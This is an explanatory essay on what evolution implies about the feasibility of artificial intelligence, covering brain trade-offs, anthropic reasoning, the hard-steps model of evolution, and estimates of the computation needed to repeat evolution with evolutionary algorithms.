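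Selection in the opposite direction gives matching results. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for learning died about 15 per cent younger, while flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies that had adapted to poor food also evolved a weaker ability to learn. These results are hard to explain as a side effect of one odd laboratory population, though nobody has identified the mechanism. Some of the harm might disappear with time. When a gene helps one trait and harms another, later mutations elsewhere in the genome often reduce the harm, but 51 generations leave little time for such mutations.

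### Abilities that people value more than selection did

Some abilities were of little use to hunter-gatherers. Bostrom and Sandberg note that few of them needed to count beyond five or ten, so selection would not have favoured people who might have been good at calculus. Concentrating on one thing for hours could even be dangerous when predators were about, so the distractibility that teachers see in pupils today may once have been useful alertness.

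Selection would not necessarily favour greater intelligence today either. Bostrom and Sandberg cite surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people with higher IQ scores had fewer children in many modern societies. Contraception, education and careers may explain this pattern, which may not last or hold everywhere. But it illustrates how an ability can improve people's income, health and satisfaction without leading them to have more children.

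Improving one mental ability can also make another worse. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (Hills and Hertwig, 2011) argues that such trade-offs limit what drugs can do as well as what evolution could do. Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) tend to help people with poor attention, but may do little for people with good attention, or even impair them. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who remembered almost everything he saw or heard, but had trouble recognising faces and following the gist of a story because every detail stood out.

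One unusual man is weak evidence for a general rule, and the effects of stimulants vary with the dose and the task. A large body of evidence also shows that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, including tests of memory, vocabulary and reasoning. If these abilities mostly competed, the scores should be negatively related. Hills and Hertwig's argument is more convincing for traits that can be too high or too low, such as how easily attention shifts, than for intelligence as a whole.

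### What neurons can't do

Some improvements may be impossible in anything made of neurons. For example, if a brain with 100 times as many neurons kept each neuron connected to the same share of the others, it would need 10,000 times as many connections. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes how larger brains avoid this by dividing into more specialised areas, with dense connections inside each area and few between them. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi therefore regards much of the extra complexity of large brains as a way of coping with their size rather than a sign of intelligence.

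Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. Doubling the width of an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40 per cent faster. If a brain doubles in length, width and height, its volume grows eightfold, and signals have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. That takes axons four times as wide and twice as long, so each axon's volume grows 32-fold, and wiring would soon crowd out everything else. Fatty insulation called myelin makes the problem much smaller, because speed in insulated axons rises roughly in proportion to width. Axons then need to be only twice as wide, so their volume grows eightfold, in step with the brain's.

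Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates already benefit from this because their neurons grow very little as their brains get larger. But axons can't shrink much further. They produce signals with ion channels, which are protein valves that heat alone can open. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel opening by accident can set off a signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six such false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but each opening would take more energy.

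Any system that processes information faces these problems in some form, because it has to keep its signals distinguishable from noise, and parts that are further apart take longer to exchange them. The brain's specific limits come from living tissue. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best, while electrical signals in a wire travel over a million times faster. Ion channels are made of protein, neurons run on sugar and oxygen from the blood, and the whole brain has to grow inside an embryo. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore count silicon chips among the things evolution was fundamentally unable to add to a brain, however useful they would have been.

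None of this shows that human brains are at a physical maximum. Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth goes somewhat further, pointing out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have similar basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation, which could mean that evolution has little left to improve. But the similarity could also come from a shared ancestor, or from constraints that all neurons share. Even a perfect circuit for smell would not settle how many such circuits a brain should have or how it should connect them.

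### Stuck, or too slow?

Evolution may also have missed improvements that neurons could support. A better arrangement might be reachable only through intermediate forms that are less fit, and a gene with several effects can keep a population at a local optimum, where every small change reduces fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of ε4, a variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E, a protein that carries fats. It increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the rate of childhood diarrhoea and may protect children's mental development. A version with only the benefits would be better, but each small change available may lose some of them.

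The slowness of evolution is a good explanation for why humans are not better at skills that only recently became useful. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or about 220 generations, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until the last few generations. Even a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs far more than 220 generations to spread through a population.

The slowness of evolution is a poor explanation for why human brains did not grow larger. If the two guppy lines diverged equally, brain size in each changed by about 2 per cent per generation. Hominin brains grew by about 52 per cent per million years, or 0.001 per cent per generation, about 2,000 times slower. The guppies were under extremely strong selection, and no species could keep up their pace for long. But brain size responds quickly when selection clearly favours large brains, so the slow growth in our ancestors implies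 that the advantages of a larger brain only slightly outweighed the disadvantages. Growth would have stopped once the two were equal.

### Why people still differ

People differ in the genes that affect intelligence, whereas they should by now be nearly alike if selection had pushed intelligence as high as human biology allows. Studies of twins and of DNA have found that differences in test scores are partly inherited, through a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, which would mean that brain size accounts for only about 11 per cent (0.33²) of the variation in ability.

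New mutations are one reason the differences persist. Each generation, mutation adds new copies of a harmful variant at a rate μ, and selection removes a share s of the existing ones. The two balance when the variant's frequency is

μ/s.

If the mutation rate μ is 10⁻⁸ and a harmful variant reduces fitness by s = 0.001, its expected frequency, μ/s, is one copy in 100,000. One such variant hardly matters, but suppose that a mutation at any of 10 million letters of DNA would slightly impair the brain. Since everyone has two copies of each letter, an average person would carry 200 of these variants. Chance alone would make the number vary by about 14 either way.

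Drift preserves other variants because their effects are too small for selection to act on. Selection can also maintain differences if a variant helps in some conditions and harms in others, or if it improves learning but reduces disease resistance or fertility. Mery and Kawecki took the abundant inherited variation in animals' learning ability as a sign that learning has drawbacks. The example with 200 harmful variants shows that variation can also persist without such a trade-off. Nobody knows how much each cause contributes in humans.

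In either case, the average is not at a ceiling. In the invented example, reducing the average number of harmful variants from 200 to 172 would bring a typical person up to the level of someone now two standard deviations above average in this respect. This would require no new mutation, larger skull or new kind of neuron. The fish and flies had unused variation of the same sort, since the fish responded to selection within 2 generations and the flies within about 15. The variation therefore shows that higher ability is biologically possible, but it doesn't rule out drawbacks like those seen in the fly larvae and the smaller guppy broods.

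### How far to trust the existing design

*Breaking Evolution's Chains* (Powell and Buchanan, 2011) compares evolution to a tinkerer in shackles, who can't plan, can't borrow a useful gene from an unrelated species, and does nothing about harm that comes after the age of reproduction. On this view, some changes to a brain could improve it. The paper rejects the opposing view that evolved systems are so finely balanced that almost any change will do damage. It argues that organisms can't be that delicately interconnected, because if changing one part always upset the rest, they could hardly have evolved at all.

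The selection experiments fit each picture only partly. Guppies whose brains changed in size by several per cent in two generations were still healthy enough to swim mazes, so a brain is not so delicate that any change ruins it. But the larger-brained fish also had smaller guts and broods, which the researchers had not intended. The learning tests alone would have made the larger brain look like a pure gain.

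Bostrom and Sandberg's question is useful because its answer can differ from one change to another. Selection has acted on brain size and everyday memory for millions of years, with plenty of inherited variation available, so a simple way of increasing either probably has a drawback. The drawback may be as small as needing the energy in half a slice of bread each day, or it may be much worse, and finding out would require experiments. There is much less reason to expect a hidden drawback in a change that makes reading easier, since selection has had almost no time to act on reading, or in one that removes a few of the harmful genetic variants everyone carries.

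## Was human intelligence a likely result of evolution or a lucky one?

Selection produced human intelligence, though it stopped well short of the most intelligent brain that human biology allows. Chalmers and Moravec conclude that engineers can produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this conclusion also requires assuming that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't establish that assumption.

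They compare two scenarios. In the easy scenario, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the hard scenario, workable designs are so rare and isolated that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. The visible universe has far fewer than 10³⁰ planets, so ours would almost certainly be the only one with human-level intelligence. Yet in both scenarios, everyone who wonders how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can only look back on the history of places where observers evolved.

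The effect doesn't apply to most other products of evolution. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, since a planet can have astronomers without having bats. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocating animals exist on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with civilisations. Finding them on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't support a similar conclusion, because every planet with a civilisation has it.

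According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire rejects this reasoning for the origin of life. He argues that the Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet before life arose, so we can ask how likely such a planet was to produce life under each hypothesis, and it makes no difference that we already know the result. But someone who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that they all won, even though each held an ordinary ticket before the draw. Philosophers disagree about whether we are in the same position as this interviewer.

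### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, a chosen set such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A number from 1 to 10 is certain after heads but has a chance of only 10/1,000 after tails, so once you see it,

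P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under this assumption, tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds become even.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the Self-Sampling Assumption favours neither scenario, since every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. We then have to look at other evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds in favour of the easy scenario by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the easy scenario has that many times more planets with people like us. Even if biologists found evidence favouring the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would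 still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one in favour of the easy one. Whitmire's method has much the same effect, since it also multiplies the odds by how much more often intelligence evolves on planets in the easy scenario.

However, the Self-Indication Assumption initially seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but usually takes several billion years, over the greatest possible ease. If intelligence arose quickly on almost every planet, few observers would find that theirs had taken 4.5 billion years, and an older civilisation might have colonised the Earth before humans could evolve.

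Some philosophers reject this result because it is so strong yet depends on almost no facts about biology. More strangely, the same rule requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. If computer simulations of people could be conscious, the rule could also turn a small initial suspicion that we are in one into near certainty.

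The Self-Sampling Assumption has a weakness too, because its results depend on the choice of reference class. If your class in the coin toss includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence of how the coin landed, and the odds stay even. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose the class. People who accept the Self-Indication Assumption need little further evidence, but for everyone else the history of life on Earth matters a great deal.

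### Clever animals outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it requires, evolved once among our own ancestors, but not that intelligence also evolved in other lineages, such as octopuses. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, is therefore evidence that the trait is not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split from our line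 about 100 million years ago and are comparable to non-human great apes in intelligence, according to a review that Shulman and Bostrom cite.

Several lines of animals evolved separately from simple worms into animals that can learn and use tools. If this took extraordinary luck, we would expect it to have happened only in our own line, so we can reject most versions of that hypothesis. But these lines also shared some conditions that could have been lucky. Eyes, for example, evolved in many groups of animals with very different anatomies, yet they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans may likewise have had a feature that made intelligence possible later. That feature, possibly neurons themselves, may have been extremely unlikely to evolve.

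A later lucky event could also have affected several lineages at once. The asteroid impact that wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago may have created opportunities for both clever birds and clever mammals. It is less likely to explain the intelligence of octopuses, which live in a very different environment.

Another problem is that the brains of crows and octopuses may be of a kind that can't be extended to human intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods don't extend easily to most other tasks. If octopus brains have a similar limit, we can learn little from their evolution about how hard it is to evolve a brain without that limit.

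### Separate circuits in birds and mammals

In 2025, three studies in *Science* examined how much of their brain circuitry birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived 320 million years ago. Much of the pallium in birds consists of rounded clusters of neurons, and they have no layered neocortex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün's estimate that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

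In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that a large part of the bird pallium, the dorsal ventricular ridge, has circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex. In both, one kind of neuron receives sensory signals from the thalamus, another combines them, and a third sends the output to other parts of the brain. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

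Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They injected chick embryos with a chemical that enters the DNA of dividing cells, to find out when each neuron formed. The first neurons to form in the ridge go on to receive signals from the thalamus, whereas other kinds form first in the mouse cortex. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex combine signals within the circuit, but the last to form in the ridge are not part of it. Gene activity in the neurons that excite other cells also differed between chicks and mice, while in inhibitory neurons it was very similar. The researchers conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to do similar work.

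*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba's team, found the same contrast between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with some exceptions. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus are similar across the groups, and certain bird neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the DNA sequences that control genes in each cell type. These sequences were highly similar between birds and mammals in inhibitory neurons and in non-neuronal cells.

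The case for separate origins assumes that inherited circuits would still develop in the same way. Not all biologists accept this assumption, and one of Zaremba's results weakens it. Neurons from different regions of a single bird embryo can mature into much the same type, so a difference in starting region does not prove separate origins. The differences in timing and gene activity make separate evolution more likely, but specialists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

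The three studies make it less likely that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the finished circuits and that both groups merely enlarged them. They don't show that planning or toolmaking evolved twice, because none of them compared a crow with an ape, and the circuits that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced process sensory information. The common ancestor must also have had a pallium and the inhibitory neurons that both groups use, so luck may have played a part at that stage or earlier.

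### Counting the hard steps

The timing of intelligence on Earth is evidence about how likely it was to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the warming Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, so intelligence appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the time available. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this is suspicious. Evolution and the life of the Sun depend on different processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take about the same time, and we should expect intelligence to typically take either much less time or much more. If it typically took much less, we should have appeared long ago. If it took much more, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would often do so late in their habitable period.

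A hard step is an evolutionary change that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful attempt, the two easiest locks took 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the others took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. The three hardest locks took similar times, although one of them is 100 times harder than another. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

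The mathematics is simple if each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous step is complete. Let λ be that chance for one step. The probability that it happens within t years is then about λt. For n steps that must happen in a fixed order, the probability is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!,

because only one of the n! possible orders counts. To find the chance that all the steps finish by time t, given that they finish within the habitable period T, we divide this by the same expression with T in place of t. The λs and n! cancel, leaving

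(t/T)ⁿ.

With t = 4.5 and T = 5.6 billion years, we get these figures. The average gap is T/(n + 1), which is also the average time left after the last step.

| Hard steps (n) | Chance of finishing as early as we did | Average gap (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21.6% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.00000003% | 0.06 |

Seven steps are quite compatible with our arrival time, twenty are unlikely, and a hundred are practically impossible. Four steps best fit the remaining 1.1 billion years, and Watson (2008) also gives four as the best guess. Carter allowed only one or two because he assumed that life could last as long as the Sun, about 10 billion years. With that figure, even three steps would have only a 9 per cent chance of finishing so early.

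The difficulty of the steps cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect the expected dates. These would be the same whether four steps each had a one-in-ten chance of happening in time or one of the four had a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. We can therefore use timing to rule out the possibility that intelligence needs a long series of lucky events, but not to rule out the hard scenario itself.

The evidence for any hard steps is also fairly weak. If intelligence normally took about 5 billion years to evolve without special luck, we would also appear about now. Carter thought this too great a coincidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends such reasoning with examples of unrelated timescales, including a count in which only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives lie between 0.1 and 10 years. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to many times the age of the universe,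 so the count only shows that coincidences are rare among quantities that vary that widely. To apply it to evolution, we would need to know that the time intelligence takes to evolve could vary as much. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats our late arrival as only weak evidence that life rarely develops intelligence.

### The last six million years

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the model lets us infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lines split, about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were seven in all. Observers probably appear soon after the last one, so it may well be recent. The other six are spread at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the last 6 million is about

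6 × 6 million / 4,500 million = 0.8 per cent.

The figure is still only about 9 per cent for the roughly 70 million years since the first primates. Human brains may have gone through thousands of small adjustments since the split, but these don't count because ordinary selection could make each of them in the time available.

This result depends on the steps being permanent. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the model to include disasters that undo a step by wiping out every species that has taken it. If such a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening in any 100 million years, an innovation has the same chance of lasting 100 million years but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting a billion. In histories that lead to observers, the steps after a fragile innovation therefore tend to follow quickly. If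 complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, hard steps will come closer together towards the present, and there may have been more of them than the basic model allows. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of disaster, because a longer interval also gives the next step more chances to happen.

### Did evolution have to wait for the Earth?

Five of the most popular candidates for the hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) calculate that the gaps between these steps average 0.84 billion years, and that the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The formula predicts an average of 0.93 billion years for five steps, so the model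 fits well.

Mills and colleagues nevertheless propose that none of the five was hard. In their account, each change happened fairly soon after the Earth's surface became suitable for it, and humans arrived late because the surface took a long time to become suitable. Large animals, for example, need plenty of oxygen, and the early atmosphere had almost none.

Mills and colleagues give explanations other than improbability for why each of the five changes seems to have happened only once. Other lineages might have made the same change and died out without leaving a trace. Plants and most algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done something very similar within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species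 of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out. The first organisms to make a change can also prevent others from making it. For example, a second origin of life had little chance once life had filled the seas and put oxygen into the air.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that any single change might have waited for the right conditions, but says that Mills and colleagues haven't explained why the changes are evenly spaced or why the time left is similar to the gaps between them. He also argues that visible alien civilisations should be common if no step towards them is hard.

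The even spacing of the events is weak support for his view, because there are only five, some with very uncertain dates, and Hanson and Watson have themselves proposed using spacing to choose candidates. The lack of detected alien civilizations is also hard to interpret, since astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky. The limited time Earth has left to support life is a better argument. If oxygen determined when animals could evolve, it would still be a coincidence that it rose late in Earth's habitable life rather than much earlier or too late, though a single coincidence of this size isn't very surprising.

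Both explanations can also be partly right, which leaves room for fewer hard steps. Suppose evolution spent 3 billion years waiting for suitable conditions. That leaves 2.6 billion years for hard steps, of which evolution used 1.5 billion. The chance that seven hard steps would all finish this early drops to 2 per cent, while the chance for one step is still 58 per cent. Observations of other planets could help settle the matter. If Mills and colleagues are right, Earth-like planets should commonly have the atmosphere that the Earth had at the same age.

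### Where luck could still have mattered

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the path to human intelligence.

| Part of the path | Main evidence | Luck that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| From the origin of life to the first neurons | Timing | A few hard steps of any difficulty |
| The first nervous systems | Timing | An unusually good basic design, shared by all clever animals |
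| From simple worms to apes, crows and octopuses | Convergence | Shared surroundings, or a human line whose brains were easier to extend |
| From apes to humans | Timing | Probably no more than one hard step, of any difficulty |

Timing is weaker evidence about the first nervous systems than the table may suggest. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet with animals, and the first design to appear fills all the available niches. If only one design in a million can be extended to human intelligence, almost no planet will ever produce it. On the rare planets that do, nervous systems appeared just as quickly as elsewhere, so their timing doesn't show that the design was lucky. Hanson calls this a try-once step, as opposed to one that evolution can keep attempting.

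The fact that only one species on Earth has built a civilisation is weak evidence about how easily human-level intelligence evolves from apes. The first species to build one will tend to take over the niche and may destroy its closest rivals, so most civilisations would be alone on their planet even if that step were easy. Neanderthals may have been such a rival, though researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove them to extinction.

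Neanderthals and Denisovans had brains as large as ours, and our own existence did not require that. This suggests that the last stage of brain growth did not depend on one lucky event in the line leading to *Homo sapiens*. But all three groups descend from an ancestor that lived several hundred thousand years ago and probably already had a large brain, so a lucky change before then could have helped them all.

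## Could computers repeat the search?

If evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, a fast enough computer might produce human-level intelligence the same way evolution did, by copying, varying and selecting simulated brains. A program that repeatedly does this with candidate solutions is called an evolutionary algorithm. Shulman and Bostrom call the argument that computers could reach intelligence this way the argument from evolutionary algorithms. They distinguish it from the looser claim that if blind evolution produced intelligence, engineering it can't be very hard. The argument works only if computers will soon be able to match the amount of selection in our evolutionary past within a practical length of time, which we can roughly check with arithmetic.

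### How much computing evolution did

Shulman and Bostrom start the count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. Engineers can skip much of what came before, such as evolving the chemistry that powers cells, because computers run on electricity. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects would have 10²⁴ neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total of 10²⁵, since fewer than 10⁷ people lived at any one time before farming and together they had under 10¹⁸ neurons.

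To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must run 10⁹ times faster than evolution did. Each second, it must simulate 10⁹ seconds of activity in each of 10²⁵ neurons, or 10³⁴ neuron-seconds in total. The computing power this takes depends on how detailed the simulation is. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOPS is the number of these a computer performs per second.

| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
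|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small.

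In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate for a report on when computers might become powerful enough for AI that transforms the world. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning. She supposed that 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment, each with a brain like a tiny roundworm's that performs about 10⁴ FLOPS. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOPS, which adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. She gave this figure only a 10 per cent weight as a guide to what engineers would need.

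Cotra's total is close to the lowest total in the table, but partly by coincidence. At 302 neurons per worm, her animals have about 3 × 10²³ neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's number, but her estimate uses about 33 FLOPS per neuron instead of 1. Combining her FLOPS per neuron with their number of neurons gives about 10⁴³ FLOP.

Other methods give very different answers. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Its own estimate, 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, is the number of operations that the energy the Earth receives from the Sun could power at the efficiency of a human body.

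Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 5 × 10³³ joules in a billion years. Bodies that each use 100 watts to run a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOPS would perform about 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP with that energy, over a million times their figure. Their estimate deserves little weight unless animals captured only a tiny share of the sunlight.

### How far away such a computer is

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest training run with a published estimate is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 AI model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate in Cotra's estimate, evolution did that much computing every 50 seconds. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) explains that developers often keep these figures secret, so larger runs may exist.

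Training runs would have to grow by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴ to get from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in a little over 20 years, since 5²⁰ is about 10¹⁴. Reaching the 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP for very simple neurons would take 25 years, and reaching the amount for the most detailed simulation would take 36.

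According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years, which would shorten the 20-year wait to about 17 years.

Training runs have grown much faster than Shulman and Bostrom expected in 2012, when they assumed that computers would become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. The best supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, so reaching 10³⁴ at that rate would have taken about 120 years. Growth has been faster because companies have bought far more chips and used them for longer, in addition to the chips themselves improving.

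Neither can continue for long. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even a run on every AI chip in the world could be only three to five times as large as a run on all of theirs.

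After that, runs could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and at that rate closing the gap to 10⁴¹ would take about 34 years. Funding would limit growth sooner. Anthropic's spending on computing is approaching 40 billion dollars a year and quadrupling annually. If that growth continued, the spending would exceed the present output of the world economy within six years.

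Energy is an even harder limit. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPS using 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 7 × 10²⁸ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 13,000 years. Repeating evolution neuron by neuron would therefore require far more efficient computers, as well as more of them.

### What could change the cost

A computer search could avoid some of evolution's waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could fix both problems, select for intelligence alone, and set a series of tests that become harder in small steps. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25.

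When researchers bred guppies for brain size, the guppies' brains changed about 2,000 times faster per generation than hominin brains did. If direct selection always helped that much, and a one-hour test could replace a year of life, these two savings would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 20 million, from 10⁴¹ to roughly 6 × 10³³ FLOP. That is still ten million times the largest known training run. This rough estimate is probably too generous, because the guppies already had plenty of inherited variation in brain size, and a one-hour test can't measure an ability that takes years of learning to develop.

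Simulating the surroundings could take more computation than all of this saves. Sempere objects to Cotra's figure because neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a computer has to simulate the world as well as the brains. He estimates that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. Running one such world for 10¹⁶ seconds would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible. But if each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals needed its own world at that level of detail, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The top of Ahuja and Schmidt's range, 10⁶⁰ FLOP, is for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

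Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. An artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning might take less computation and work better. Robots in the real world would need no simulated surroundings, but they would have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

Repeating the search could take even more computation if evolving human intelligence required luck. If only one planet in a million with early animals ever produces human-level intelligence, a computer might have to repeat the whole search a million times. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate by Ege Erdil that accounting for this could increase the computation required by up to six orders of magnitude. An engineer who starts with working artificial neurons can avoid repeating any lucky steps that led to the first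 real neurons, but not any that came later.

### Evolving networks and learning rules

Most experiments with artificial evolution have been much smaller than these estimates. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, a method that starts with networks that connect inputs directly to outputs. Mutations change the strength of a connection, add a new connection, or insert a neuron into an existing connection. Each new connection gets a number that descendant networks inherit, so the program can line up matching parts when it combines two networks.

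A new neuron usually makes a network worse until later mutations adjust its connections. The NEAT algorithm therefore groups similar networks into species that compete mainly within themselves, which gives new structures time to improve. In a test that required balancing two poles on a moving cart, NEAT found a solution after trying about 3,600 networks on average. Without this grouping, it needed about 25,600 and failed in a quarter of the runs. The solutions contained only a few neurons.

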